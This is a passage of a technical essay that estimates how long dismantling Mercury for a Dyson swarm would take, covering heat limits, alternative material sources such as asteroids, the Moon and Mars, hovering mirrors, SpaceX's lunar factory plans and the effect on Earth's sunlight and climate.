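With a five-year wait, the growth rate λ is 0.98 per year, so the swarm doubles every eight months. That is less time than it takes to build one collector, because each collector sends up material for hundreds of others before the first of those is finished.

The table counts time until the total energy spent on lifting reaches Mercury's binding energy, 1.80 × 10^30 joules. The last column assumes that the launchers send up the usable half of the rock first, which doubles g.

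| Wait from rock to working collector | Doubling time | Time to dismantle Mercury | With the usable half first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 35 years | 32 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years | 9 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

The time in the first row is four years longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's result. Sending up the usable half first removes nearly all of this difference, so a different treatment of waste rock may explain it. The doubling time in the last row is close to the 13 to 16 days that Binder estimated for a solar industry on Earth.

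The total time is much less sensitive to the other assumptions. If the launchers got a hundredth of the power instead of a tenth, the job would take about 58 years instead of 35. Starting with a thousand square kilometres of panels would shorten the job by seven years. Armstrong and Sandberg say more generally that a small number of cycles finishes the job as long as the feedback loop works at all.

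"Eternity in Six Hours" reports that most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years, and in the model 98 percent of it does. Because so much leaves so late, Mercury is gone before the swarm is complete. When the last rock leaves, the working collectors catch only about 0.4 percent of the Sun's light. The rest of the swarm is still in production, and the last of it takes another five years to reach its orbit.

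At the start of the schedule, the collectors take about 19 of the 35 years to match the power that panels on Mercury's sunlit side could supply without any launches. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also describes this early stretch as suspiciously slow. A builder that covered the planet with panels first could skip much of it if it could make panels on the ground in less than five years.

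The assumption that half the planet is usable also leaves out some difficulty. Any machine that copies itself needs particular elements in particular proportions, and *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* argues that no planet has them evenly mixed. A factory in the middle of a plain of almost pure silicate needs other factories to send it everything else, so the builder has to run a planet-wide transport system as well as a mine. Sandberg has said his main headache is the related problem of working out how many of each machine to build at any given time.

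### A surface hotter than the Sun

In the last four years the plan runs into trouble with heat. The launchers have to supply almost all of Mercury's binding energy in that time, so their average power is

1.80 × 10^30 J / 1.26 × 10^8 s = 1.43 × 10^22 W

Lifting gets only a tenth of the total, so the collectors must deliver ten times as much, 1.43 × 10^23 watts. This is about 1/2,700 of solar output, but all of it arrives at one small planet. The tenth that does the lifting leaves with the rock, as gravitational energy. Suppose the other nine-tenths turns into heat at the surface. Mercury has a surface area of 74.8 million square kilometres, according to ESA's *Meet Mercury*, so each square metre has to get rid of 1.7 × 10^9 watts. The temperature at which it can do so is

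T = (1.7 × 10^9 / 5.67 × 10^-8)^(1/4) ≈ 13,000 K

The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 K. Iron and silicates melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K, and even the most heat-resistant ceramic known melts at about 4,000 K, according to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. That essay calculates a temperature of 97,000 K for Mercury's surface, but it assumes that Mercury receives the Sun's entire output, which never happens in the plan. The plan's own average is already too hot, and because the power keeps rising, the surface would pass 18,000 K by the end.

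Some of the nine-tenths would go into breaking chemical bonds instead of becoming heat. But *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* estimates that breaking rock down into its elements takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram, and nine-tenths of the plan's power averages 49 megajoules per kilogram. Breaking down all the rock this way would lower the surface temperature only to about 12,500 K.

This objection was raised before the plan was proposed. In the exchange in *SPACE*, Leitl (1999) told Bradbury that even perfect nanotechnology would leave open how much energy a planet's surface can tolerate, which he called "a very stringent constraint indeed". Bradbury had already allowed that the power might at some point exceed any possible cooling, and he then admitted that he had glossed over the problem, though he thought three or four solutions were available.

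### Can so much power reach Mercury at all?

An online critic of the plan raised a more drastic objection, that nobody could deliver this much power to Mercury. Mirrors and lenses can't make sunlight brighter than the surface it came from. If they could, they would heat an object until it was hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce free energy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

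The principle is correct for mirrors. At best, they could fill Mercury's whole sky with images of the Sun. Each square metre of ground would then receive what a square metre of the Sun's surface gives off, about 62 million watts, and the whole planet would receive 4.7 × 10^21 watts. The plan needs 30 times as much. The critic put the gap at up to a billionfold after taking the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's, when it is about 285 times.

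Sandberg replied that the collectors turn sunlight into electricity and then into microwaves, which antennas on Mercury turn back into current, so the plan does not focus sunlight onto the planet. Each conversion loses some energy, but not several orders of magnitude. The original paper mentions large mirrors, but these concentrate light onto engines inside the swarm, and the engines' output goes to Mercury.

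The critic replied, mistakenly, that the second law covers every method of concentrating power, including this one. The law forbids heat to flow from a cooler body to a hotter one only if nothing else changes, and in the plan the collectors also release two-thirds of the energy as heat at a few hundred kelvins. The rest is work, which has no temperature and can be concentrated into as small a space as the equipment can withstand. For the same reason, an electric arc powered by solar panels can be hotter than the Sun's surface. For collectors at about 630 K, the theoretical limit on converting solar heat into work is 89 percent, and the plan assumes 33 percent.

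Sandberg is right that the power can reach Mercury. The critic's other objection, that machinery there would melt once it used the power, is sound. Sandberg agreed that removing waste heat is "by no means trivial" and could slow mining that is too concentrated in one place.

### How long a surface that stays solid would take

A builder that wants to keep its machines has to limit the power so that the surface stays cool enough. Let E be the binding energy and S the planet's surface area. The plan releases nine joules of heat for every joule of lifting, so the shortest possible time is

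t = 9E / σT⁴S

If Mercury's whole surface were at 1,000 K, about 300 degrees hotter than the warmest places there today, it would radiate 4.2 × 10^18 watts. Radiating away 1.62 × 10^31 joules at that rate would take about 120,000 years. This estimate is too low because the surface shrinks as the planet does. Accounting for the shrinking area layer by layer multiplies the time by 5/3, to about 200,000 years.

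The next table uses the simpler formula and shows how much depends on the share of the power that becomes heat on the ground.

| Surface temperature | Nine-tenths becomes heat | Half becomes heat | One-tenth becomes heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 120,000 years | 13,000 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K (iron and rock melt) | 7,600 years | 840 years | 93 years |
| 3,000 K (iron and rock boil) | 1,500 years | 170 years | 18 years |
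| 4,000 K (best ceramic melts) | 470 years | 53 years | 6 years |

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* uses the middle case and concludes that heat would add decades to millennia, depending on the temperature the machines can withstand. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* puts the time needed to build a Dyson swarm at several centuries at least, and more likely many millennia.

Faster factories barely shorten the work. The swarm reaches the 1,000 K limit after about 23 years with a five-year wait and after one year with a one-month wait. From then on, digging proceeds at the same speed in both cases, so under these assumptions the shorter wait saves 22 years out of 120,000.

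### Getting the heat off the planet

The last column of the table suggests that the most useful change would be to do as little of the work as possible on the ground. Armstrong and Sandberg never specify where the nine-tenths ends up, but in one passage they imagine a mine on Mercury sending raw material to a factory in orbit. If all the refining and manufacturing happened there, its heat would go straight into space, and only losses in the power receivers, the digging and the launchers would heat Mercury. Bradbury (1999), in *Planetary Dismantlement*, thought that receivers tuned to a single wavelength of laser light could turn 70 to 90 percent of it into electricity. If the whole chain on the ground reached 90 percent, the four-year finish would heat the surface to 4,400 K instead of 13,000 K. That would still melt everything. To finish in four years at 1,000 K, with the ground cooled only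 by its own radiation, the machines would have to be 99.97 percent efficient.

Bradbury's next idea was to enlarge the surface. Machines would grow tall diamond towers from the ground, pump coolant up through them, and spread radiator panels across the tops. For the plan as written, the panels would need an area of 2.3 × 10^18 square metres to hold the surface at 1,000 K, about 30,000 times the area of Mercury. Arranged as a sphere around the planet, they would have a radius of 420,000 kilometres, a little more than the distance from Earth to the Moon. Mercury could supply the material, since at one kilogram per square metre the panels would use less than a hundred-thousandth of its mass. The obstacle is holding them up. Mercury turns once in 59 days, and a satellite that kept pace with the ground would have to orbit so far out that the Sun's gravity would pull it away. The towers therefore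 couldn't hang from orbit like a space elevator and would have to be supported from the ground.

If the ground machinery were 90 percent efficient, the builder would need only 1/81 of that radiating area. The sphere would then have a radius of about 47,000 kilometres, 19 times Mercury's. Nobody has designed a structure of this size either.

Heat can also leave with the cargo. Bradbury imagined melting the planet, freezing the outside of each load just long enough to launch it, and letting it cool in space. Rock holds roughly 500 joules per kilogram for each degree, so a load that leaves 1,000 degrees hotter than it started carries away half a megajoule per kilogram. That is only 1 percent of the heat the original plan would release on the ground, which is 49 megajoules per kilogram, but more efficient machinery would release much less. At 90 percent efficiency the average loss is 0.6 megajoules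 per kilogram, and the cargo could carry most of it away. At 95 percent it could carry away all of it, even from the original surface, where lifting takes the most energy. Launching faster would also remove heat faster, so this method has no fixed speed limit like the one radiation imposes.

In theory, a very efficient version of the plan might escape the heat limit. It would still have to transfer its heat to the cargo, which works only if the machines are hotter than the rock they are loading, and rock from Mercury's deep interior is already hot. Armstrong and Sandberg also worried about how to cool the core, and suggested that its heat might help to power the project. Taking the planet apart in four years would mean launching an average of 35 kilograms per second from every square metre of the original surface. Mines across the whole planet would deepen by more than half a kilometre a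 day. Even with no losses, each square metre would receive 190 million watts, three times what the same area of the Sun's surface gives off. Leitl doubted that launch coils could send much heat away in the cargo when the coils themselves get so hot, and nobody has produced a design that answers this objection.

Storing the heat in the planet would delay the problem only briefly. Bradbury hoped that a warmer Mercury would be softer and easier to take apart, but the plan's heat would be enough to warm the whole planet by almost 100,000 degrees if it spread evenly. But almost all of it would stay near the machines, because conduction alone carries heat only about 25 metres through silicate rock in a decade.

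Bradbury's last resort was to boil the planet and catch the vapour on thin condensing surfaces. When Leitl asked how anyone would intercept the vapour, Bradbury suggested doing it from a great distance, perhaps 100,000 kilometres. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* finds that at 97,000 K the average iron atom moves faster than Mercury's escape speed, so the planet would boil away without any launchers. At 13,000 K the average atom moves at about 2,200 metres per second, but it needs 4,300 to escape. The method suits a builder that already has a large share of the Sun's output, which dismantling Mercury is supposed to provide.

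The same essay also suggests a gentler method, in which launchers would throw rock only a few hundred metres up and a heavy cup-shaped satellite would pass low over the surface and catch it. The collision would turn about half the energy into heat, but this would end up in the satellite, which could radiate it into space. How large the cup must be to survive the impact is an open problem.

Heat makes the 31-year schedule unworkable if the processing takes place on the ground. With processing in orbit, the schedule depends on launchers and receivers that are about 95 percent efficient and work at intensities far beyond what any machine has reached. Centuries seem a more reasonable guess for dismantling the whole planet, though no law of physics rules out a faster schedule.

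### A thinner swarm needs little of Mercury

All these times are for lifting the entire planet, which only a swarm of heavy collectors would need. A complete sphere of bare iron film at Mercury's distance, at 8 grams per square metre, would use about a thousandth of the planet. Suppose that, as in the original plan, half of the lifted material is useless and nine-tenths of the power becomes heat on the ground. With the surface at 1,000 K, the builder could still lift the material for that sphere in about 400 years. A swarm of statites at 0.8 grams per square metre would use one ten-thousandth of Mercury, and the builder could lift the material in about 40 years under the same heat limit.

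Real collectors also need frames, engines and transmitters, so these are the most favourable cases. Since 2013, Sandberg has nevertheless come to prefer hovering collectors made of lightweight foil, which need several orders of magnitude less material, and has remarked that "Mercury is safe" as a result. But a builder could still surround the Sun with foil and take Earth's sunlight while Mercury was almost whole.

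### How long would an AI need?

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, complains that almost nobody tries to estimate how long AI would need to build such things. Forecasters often expect Dyson swarms, nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years of AI taking over AI research. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly at that point. But forecasters also assume that the main thing missing is a large supply of excellent workers, and they rarely examine how hard any particular technology would be to develop.

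Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, defining it precisely, and specifying how many copies of the AI would work on it, how fast they would run and what physical equipment they would control. The forecaster would then estimate the time or resources they would need. Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that a weaker case is still informative. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, the estimate would show which further abilities the forecast depends on.

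Epoch AI cites Armstrong and Sandberg's paper as a striking example of exploratory engineering, but objects that it makes no detailed assumptions about AI. The only public work Epoch AI could think of that does is Binder's, on solar power after human-level AI. The objection is fair to the Mercury plan. The plan's most important number is the five years it allows for turning rock into a collector. The paper's only justification for this round figure is that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. The many retellings that shorten it to a year or a month aren't based on a design either.

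A proper estimate would also have to separate physical limits from the things intelligence can change. Better engineers, human or artificial, could shorten the wait, make the collectors thinner and move the refining into orbit. Any of these could save a great deal of time, but a square metre of ground at 1,000 K would still radiate no more than 57,000 watts.

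## Asteroids, the Moon or Mars as the source of material

The Mercury plan uses up a planet because it allows 3.92 kilograms for each square metre of collector. Mirrors and solar cells can be far lighter. In 1985 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued that a swarm of "space structures" would block only 1 percent of a star's light. Carrigan replied that this argument seems to ignore collectors made of thin silicon chips, solar panels or carbon nanotubes. If collectors can be that thin, a builder might get all the material from asteroids, the Moon or a shallow layer of a planet's crust.

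### Spreading out the asteroid belt

The main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, has a total mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, or 3 percent of the Moon's. Spread over a complete sphere around the Sun, it would supply

2.4 × 10^21 kg / 4.21 × 10^22 m² = 57 g/m² at Mercury's distance

2.4 × 10^21 kg / 2.81 × 10^23 m² = 8.5 g/m² at Earth's distance

Fifty-seven grams per square metre is enough for a layer of iron 7 thousandths of a millimetre thick, or a layer of aluminium slightly thicker than kitchen foil. The figure for Earth's distance from the Sun is enough for about one thousandth of a millimetre of iron, as thin as the film Armstrong and Sandberg thought likely for their collectors.

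Dark, carbon-rich asteroids hold most of the belt's mass, however, and meteorites of that type are only about a fifth iron and 1 percent aluminium. The iron alone would supply 11 grams per square metre at Mercury's distance from the Sun, which is more than the bare film needs, but only 1.7 grams at Earth's distance. A builder would also need to find uses for the silicon, magnesium and carbon.

Asteroids have such weak gravity that lifting a kilogram off Ceres, the largest, takes 0.13 megajoules, compared with 9 on Mercury. Ceres holds nearly two-fifths of the belt's mass, and the four largest asteroids together hold about 60 percent. The rest is spread among more than a million bodies over a kilometre across and many more smaller ones, all on separate orbits. Two asteroids typically pass each other at around 5 kilometres per second. Cancelling that speed takes 12.5 megajoules per kilogram,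 so gathering rock from across the belt would take more energy than lifting it off Mercury. Building separate factories on the larger asteroids would make more sense.

The belt is also far from the Sun. Sunlight there is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, so a complete sphere would need about fifty times the area of one at Mercury's distance, and the belt could supply only 1.2 grams per square metre. Sending rock from the belt to Mercury's distance takes about 41 megajoules per kilogram, and the rock would then have to slow by 15 kilometres per second to join a swarm there.

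Finished collectors could avoid this by using sunlight to move inward. A thin mirror tilted so that sunlight pushes against its direction of travel loses speed and spirals toward the Sun. At 8 grams per square metre, the trip to Mercury's distance would take roughly three years, and at 57 grams about twenty. The belt is therefore a plausible source if the builder can make collectors on the asteroids, but a poor one if it has to ship ore.

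### The lightest possible swarm

A statite marks the practical lower limit on a mirror's weight, and its areal density follows from balancing two forces. Let the mirror have area A and areal density σ, at distance r from the Sun, which has mass M and output L. Light carries momentum equal to its energy divided by the speed of light, c, and reflection doubles the push:

push of sunlight = 2LA / 4πr²c

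pull of gravity = GMσA / r²

The mirror hovers when the two are equal. The area and the distance then cancel, leaving

σ = L / 2πGMc = 1.53 g/m²

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a complete layer of hovering mirrors would have a mass of 6.4 × 10^19 kilograms. That is a fifteenth of the mass of Ceres, or as much rock as stripping Mercury's whole surface to a depth of 300 metres would yield. At Earth's distance, the mirrors would need a little less than half the mass of Ceres. Even lighter mirrors would not save much material, because sunlight would push them outward unless they tilted or carried extra weight.

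The difficulty is making the mirror's frame, steering and other equipment light enough. Aluminium still reflects when it is only 15 millionths of a millimetre thick, according to McInnes, and a film that thin weighs 0.04 grams per square metre. That leaves about 97 percent of the mirror's permitted weight, or about a gram and a half per square metre, for everything else.

### Whether hovering mirrors stay in place

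A lone statite far from the Sun only drifts when something nudges it. Close to the Sun it is unstable, because light from the edges of the Sun's disc hits the mirror at an angle and pushes it less effectively. If the mirror slips inward, sunlight offsets less of the Sun's gravity, and the mirror keeps falling.

McInnes also studied rigid mirrors much larger than the Sun, which could in theory tow a star. A flat disc of even thickness is always unstable, but a lightweight mirror with nearly all its mass in a ring around the rim can be stable if it hovers farther from the Sun than 0.71 times the ring's radius. One such mirror could catch up to a third of the Sun's light.

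For a swarm, the important case is the dense cloud that holds itself in place because its inner mirrors dim the light for the outer ones. Let τ measure the dimming, so that a fraction e^(−τ) of the light gets through. A mirror at that depth can hover only if its areal density is

σ = 1.53 × e^(−τ) g/m²

If an outer mirror is disturbed, it swings in and out with a period equal to the orbital period at that distance divided by √τ. When τ is 1, 37 percent of the light gets through, and the outer mirrors can weigh only 0.56 grams per square metre. At Earth's distance, each swing would then take a year. Blocking 97 percent of the light would require outer mirrors weighing about 0.04 grams per square metre, which is the weight of the aluminium film without a frame.

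Dimming may not stabilise the cloud, because the Sun's power still has to escape through the outer layers as scattered light or infrared, and both push on whatever they strike. McInnes represents this extra push as a constant and finds that it can destabilise the cloud's outer edge. But once the cloud has reached a steady temperature, the total power flowing outward is the same at every depth. If the sheets respond to infrared as strongly as to sunlight, the total push falls off no faster than gravity, and the dimming no longer has a stabilising effect.

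The cloud's own gravity also helps hold it together, but very weakly. In a cloud with the mass of the hovering swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, one swing under this force alone would take roughly 40,000 years. The model leaves out planets because the builder may have used them as material. If Jupiter and Earth were still there, hovering mirrors would probably need steering, as orbiting ones do.

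### A small swarm built on Mars

Smith chose Mars as the place to build a swarm after comparing the planets' gravity, sunlight, composition and surface conditions. The giant planets have no solid surface and little metal, Earth has strong gravity, and Venus is hot enough to ruin most machinery. Mercury came second, mainly because it is hard to reach. Entering orbit there requires a speed change of 12.6 kilometres per second, compared with 2.8 at Mars.

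Composition also favoured Mars. Its crust is 14 percent iron, while Mercury's is only 1 percent, since most of Mercury's iron is in the core. But Mercury's crust is 7 percent aluminium and about 35 kilometres thick, which is enough to provide 12 grams of aluminium for each square metre of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance. A builder making thin mirrors would therefore not need to dig down to the core.

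Smith's design has 5.5 billion satellites orbiting Mars. Each weighs 290 kilograms and unfolds a mirror 20 metres across, which directs sunlight to stations on the Martian surface. Heat engines or solar cells at the stations make electricity, and an infrared beam carries the power to satellites near Earth, which send it down as microwaves. At the average distance between Earth and Mars, 0.74 to 2.77 percent of the sunlight striking the mirrors reaches users on Earth as power. At the higher efficiency, the system would supply the 18.5 terawatts the world used in 2019.

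An electromagnetic track 10 kilometres long, drawing 871 megawatts, would launch one satellite every five seconds. A single track would need about 870 years to launch them all. Smith adds one track a year, which shortens this to about 45 years, or 50 with the initial setup. The timetable depends almost entirely on how fast the builder adds tracks. If the number of tracks doubled every two years, the launches would take about 17 years.

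Some of Smith's figures need correcting. Smith puts Mars 1.88 AU from the Sun, but that is the length of its year in Earth years, and the true distance is 1.52 AU. Sunlight there is about 50 percent stronger than Smith assumed, which reduces the number of satellites needed. But Smith also ignores the half of each orbit that a satellite spends in shadow, and the two corrections together raise the number to about seven billion. At the 5 centimetre thickness Smith gives, each mirror would weigh 84 tonnes, not 89 kilograms. To weigh 89 kilograms, it would have to be about a thousand times thinner.

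The planned altitude of 55 kilometres is a more serious mistake, because drag from the Martian atmosphere would pull a mirror that size out of orbit almost at once. Even the much thinner air at around 100 kilometres is dense enough for spacecraft to use it to slow down. A higher orbit would solve this, but the beams would spread out more, so the ground stations would have to be larger.

Mars would lose almost nothing to this project. The satellites Smith describes total 1.6 billion tonnes, less than the world's yearly steel output, and would deliver one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. But they weigh 0.92 kilograms per square metre of mirror, so a complete swarm covering a sphere at Mars's distance from the Sun would take 94 percent of the planet's mass. At Mercury's distance, a complete swarm would take 12 percent of Mercury's mass.

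Smith's reasons for choosing Mars apply mostly to people who have to send workers and heavy equipment from Earth. Once factories can build more factories, the first shipments matter much less, and Mercury's stronger sunlight matters more.

### Factories on the Moon

The Moon is the only one of these sources that a company has told investors it intends to use. SpaceX's stock market prospectus described lunar factories that would make AI satellites from local materials and chips shipped from Earth, according to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A mass driver would then launch them without rockets. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in February 2026 that this method could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year, according to Universe Today. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes Musk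 as adding that it would harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power".

If 1,000 terawatts of capacity were added every year, reaching 1 percent of the Sun's output would take 3.8 billion years, or 32 years if the annual addition doubled each year. SpaceX's prospectus refers to a smaller amount, "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth", according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*.

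Musk has a good reason to look to the Moon for production on this scale. At the 70 kilowatts per tonne that SpaceX advertises for its first orbital data centres, 1,000 terawatts of satellites would weigh 14 billion tonnes. Launching that much from Earth each year on Starship would use fuel at an average rate of about 230 terawatts, more than ten times world energy use. The Moon has no air, and lifting a kilogram off it takes only 2.8 megajoules, so a perfectly efficient mass driver could launch the same mass each year with an average of 1.3 terawatts.

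The chips would still be a bottleneck. If they made up just 1 percent of the satellites' weight, 140 million tonnes of them would have to be launched from Earth each year. Hourly Starship flights carrying 200 tons each, which is Musk's goal, would deliver less than 2 million. Production on the scale Musk described would therefore require chip factories on the Moon too, but lunar rock contains very little of the carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen that much of industry uses.

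Musk told investors in August that robotic lunar factories would arrive "faster than you think", as Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. But SpaceX warns in its prospectus that its lunar projects are at an early stage, rely on unproven technology and may never become commercially viable. Nobody has yet made a satellite from lunar rock, and the work for now is mostly about transport. In November NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver equipment to the Moon, and it plans to build up power and cargo systems there between 2029 and 2032, according to Osmonbekov.

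### Which source is cheapest, and when a planet has to go

The table compares the energy needed to lift material from the surface of each body. The fourth column shows how long the sunlight falling on one square metre there would take to supply the energy to lift one kilogram, if all of it could be used. The values in the last column are for the entire body spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

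| Source | Energy to lift 1 kg (MJ) | Sunlight (W/m²) | Time to lift 1 kg | Whole body at Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 0.13 | 180 | 12 minutes | 22 g/m² |
| Mercury | 9.0 | 9,080 | 17 minutes | 7.8 kg/m² |
| Moon | 2.8 | 1,360 | 35 minutes | 1.7 kg/m² |
| Mars | 12.7 | 590 | 6 hours | 15 kg/m² |

Lifting a kilogram of material takes the least energy on Ceres, but Mercury's stronger sunlight nearly makes up for its stronger gravity. Mercury's material is also in one place and already close to the Sun, which makes it the best source for a complete swarm. The Moon is better for a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, or for a builder whose factories are still on Earth. Mars is the worst of the four, because lifting a kilogram there takes the most energy and, if local sunlight supplies the power, by far the most time.

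At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the asteroid belt could supply a complete swarm of collectors weighing up to 57 grams per square metre if the builder could use all of its material, or 11 grams if it used only the iron. Collectors of 78 grams per square metre would take 1 percent of Mercury's mass, a surface layer about 15 kilometres deep. The Moon and the belt together would be enough for collectors of up to 1.8 kilograms per square metre, but this would use up the whole Moon. Only heavier collectors would require a large part of a planet. At Earth's distance, the swarm would have to cover 6.7 times the area, so each of these limits would be 6.7 times lower.

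These limits cover only the equipment that collects the power. SpaceX's first data-centre satellites weigh about 3.6 kilograms per square metre of solar panel, mostly because of the other equipment they carry. A complete swarm of them at Earth's distance would weigh 1.0 × 10^24 kilograms, more than Mercury and Mars combined. A swarm closer to the Sun would need less panel area but just as many computers to use the same amount of power. For the asteroid belt to supply enough material, the satellites would have to use about 29 kilowatts per kilogram, some 400 times more than SpaceX's design. A builder can collect sunlight and leave every planet nearly whole, but may still need a planet's worth of material to run computers on all of it.

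## A swarm inside Earth's orbit and the sunlight Earth would lose

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would end daylight on Earth, whether its collectors were heavy plates or thin foil. Earth could then freeze or overheat, depending on where the swarm's heat went.

### The light goes in the last few years

A swarm that doubles every eight months covers almost nothing for most of its history. In the model of the Mercury plan where rock takes five years to become a working collector, the last rock leaves Mercury in year 35 and the last collectors start working in year 40.

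The shading follows from the launches. Once a planet has shrunk to a fraction f of its mass, f^(5/3) of its binding energy is still left to spend. Launch power grows by a factor of e^0.98 a year, so the share of the energy still unspent s years before the last launch is 1 − e^(−0.98s). Setting the two equal gives f, and 1 − f is the share of the planet already launched. That material is at work five years later, so s years before the swarm is complete,

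share of sunlight blocked = 1 − (1 − e^(−0.98s))^(3/5)

The last column below shows how far Earth's 255 K radiating temperature would eventually fall if nothing replaced the lost light.

| Time before completion | Sunlight blocked | Fall in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.003% | less than 0.01 degrees |
| 5 years | 0.4% | 0.3 degrees |
| 4 years | 1.2% | 0.8 degrees |
| 3 years | 3% | 2 degrees |
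| 2 years | 9% | 6 degrees |
| 1 year | 25% | 17 degrees |
| 6 months | 43% | 34 degrees |

The Sun's output varies by about 0.1 percent over its eleven-year cycle, according to *Ground to Dust*. The swarm would not dim Earth's sunlight by more than that until six and a half years before the end. With a one-month wait, Earth would go from losing 1 percent of its sunlight to losing all of it in about ten weeks.

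This sudden ending depends on growth staying exponential until the swarm is complete. If heat on Mercury's surface limits the launches, the light fades more steadily. A swarm built at a constant rate over four centuries would remove 1 percent of Earth's sunlight every four years.

The table also assumes that the builder spreads the collectors evenly. A ring in the plane of Earth's orbit, just tall enough to hide the Sun's whole disc, would black out Earth completely while covering only 0.74 percent of the sphere. The builder would have enough collectors for it four and a half years before completion. A thin ring along Mercury's orbit would do far less harm, because that orbit tilts 7 degrees from Earth's. It would come between Earth and the Sun for only about a week in May and another in November, the months when Mercury sometimes crosses the Sun's face.

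Complete coverage may take collectors with a larger total area than the sphere they occupy, because some collectors shade others. If they are positioned at random and their total area equals the sphere's, 37 percent of the light gets through, which would leave Earth with slightly less sunlight than Mars gets now. Blocking 99 percent of the light would take 4.6 times the sphere's area.

### Darkness with or without cold

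If the builder uses all the collected power within the swarm, each square metre of the sphere has to radiate the full 9,080 watts that it receives, at a temperature of

T = (9,080 / 5.67 × 10^-8)^(1/4) ≈ 630 K

This heat spreads out as sunlight does. At Earth's distance it covers 6.7 times the area it covered at the swarm, so each square metre gets 9,080 / 6.7 = 1,360 watts, as much as sunlight delivers now.

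Plants could not use the infrared radiation from the swarm. They need wavelengths between about 0.4 and 0.7 thousandths of a millimetre, and a surface at 630 K radiates most strongly at 4.6 thousandths. Only about one part in 22 billion of the energy it radiates is visible light. From Earth, the swarm would look like a black disc 45 degrees wide, about 85 times the width of the Sun, and stars would be visible at noon.

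Photosynthesis would stop, and nearly all food production with it. People would starve long before they ran short of oxygen. Even if all the world's plants burned or rotted, they would use up only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air.

Earth's temperature is harder to predict. Earth reflects 30 percent of sunlight, but water and ice absorb most infrared at these wavelengths. The next table uses an assumed reflectance of 10 percent for the swarm's heat.

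| Share of the Sun's output reaching Earth's distance as infrared | Heat absorbed (W/m²) | Radiating temperature |
|---|---|---|
| All | 306 | 271 K (−2 °C) |
| Two-thirds | 204 | 245 K (−28 °C) |
| One-third | 102 | 206 K (−67 °C) |
| None | 0 | 35 K (−238 °C), from Earth's internal heat |
| Sunlight today, for comparison | 238 | 255 K (−18 °C) |

The surface is now 33 degrees warmer than Earth's radiating temperature, but that difference would change if infrared from the swarm replaced sunlight. Water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of the incoming heat high in the air, and some of it would return to space without warming the ground.

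In the first case, overheating is a greater danger than cold. Earth would absorb 306 watts per square metre, more than the roughly 280 that a warm, wet atmosphere can radiate. That limit comes from atmospheres that sunlight heats from below, so it may not hold for one that absorbs so much heat near the top. Settling this would take a climate model designed for this kind of radiation.

People discussing the Mercury plan online have predicted much colder temperatures. In one estimate, Earth's surface would freeze within months and the oceans within centuries. That estimate includes the lost sunlight but not the infrared the swarm would emit in its place, so it describes the case in which none of the swarm's heat reaches Earth. This could happen if the builder sent the energy out of the solar system or aimed the swarm's radiators away from Earth.

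Even then, the oceans would take tens of thousands of years to freeze to the bottom. The air would cool by about 2 degrees a day at first, and the top 100 metres of the sea would reach freezing point in roughly a year. Mixing with deeper water could delay the ice by several more years. Once ice covered the sea, it would insulate the water below, and it would be about 100 metres thick after a century.

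Another estimate puts the average surface temperature at −60 °C. It assumes that the swarm radiates two-thirds of the energy as heat and that the other third, which the collectors turn into useful power, never comes back as heat. That is reasonable if the power leaves the solar system, for example in beams that push spacecraft. If the builder uses it to run computers inside the swarm, that third also turns into heat and reaches Earth. The estimate is too low even if the assumption holds, because two-thirds of the heat gives a radiating temperature of −28 °C, and −60 °C would require only 38 percent of the heat.

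### How large a gap has to be

To preserve all of Earth's sunlight, a gap in the swarm would have to cover more than 4.5 × 10^-10 of it, the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth receives, because the Sun is not a point. If it were, a gap with a radius of about 2,500 kilometres would be enough at Mercury's distance.

The Sun's radius is 696,000 kilometres, 109 times Earth's, and light reaches Earth from every part of the disc. The rays that will hit Earth fill a cone that starts as wide as the Sun and narrows to the width of Earth. With R☉ and R⊕ for the radii of the Sun and Earth, r for the swarm's distance and d for Earth's, the radius of the cone at the swarm is

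ρ = R☉ − (R☉ − R⊕) × r/d

ρ = 696,000 − 690,000 × 0.387 ≈ 429,000 km

A gap of this size covers

ρ² / 4r² = 1.4 × 10^-5

of the sphere, or one part in 73,000. This is 30,000 times the area that the point-Sun calculation gives. Through the smaller gap, an observer on Earth would see only a speck of the Sun's surface. The light would be about 13 times as bright as a full Moon, which is far too dim for crops.

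Most of the light that passes through the larger gap misses Earth. This light amounts to 5 × 10^21 watts, about 260 million times the power the world uses now. The builder could recover much of it with a second group of collectors farther from the Sun, where the cone is narrower.

### Collectors keep crossing the gap

A gap that lets sunlight through to Earth has to follow Earth around the Sun once a year, while the collectors at Mercury's distance go round in 88 days. One proposed solution is to leave a permanently empty band in the plane of Earth's orbit, so that no collector comes between Earth and the Sun. The band would have to cover 0.74 percent of the sphere, compared with 0.004 percent if the Sun were a point, because sunlight reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disk.

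Orbiting collectors cannot leave such a band empty. Every orbit lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, so a collector either crosses Earth's orbital plane twice per orbit or stays in that plane and never leaves the band.

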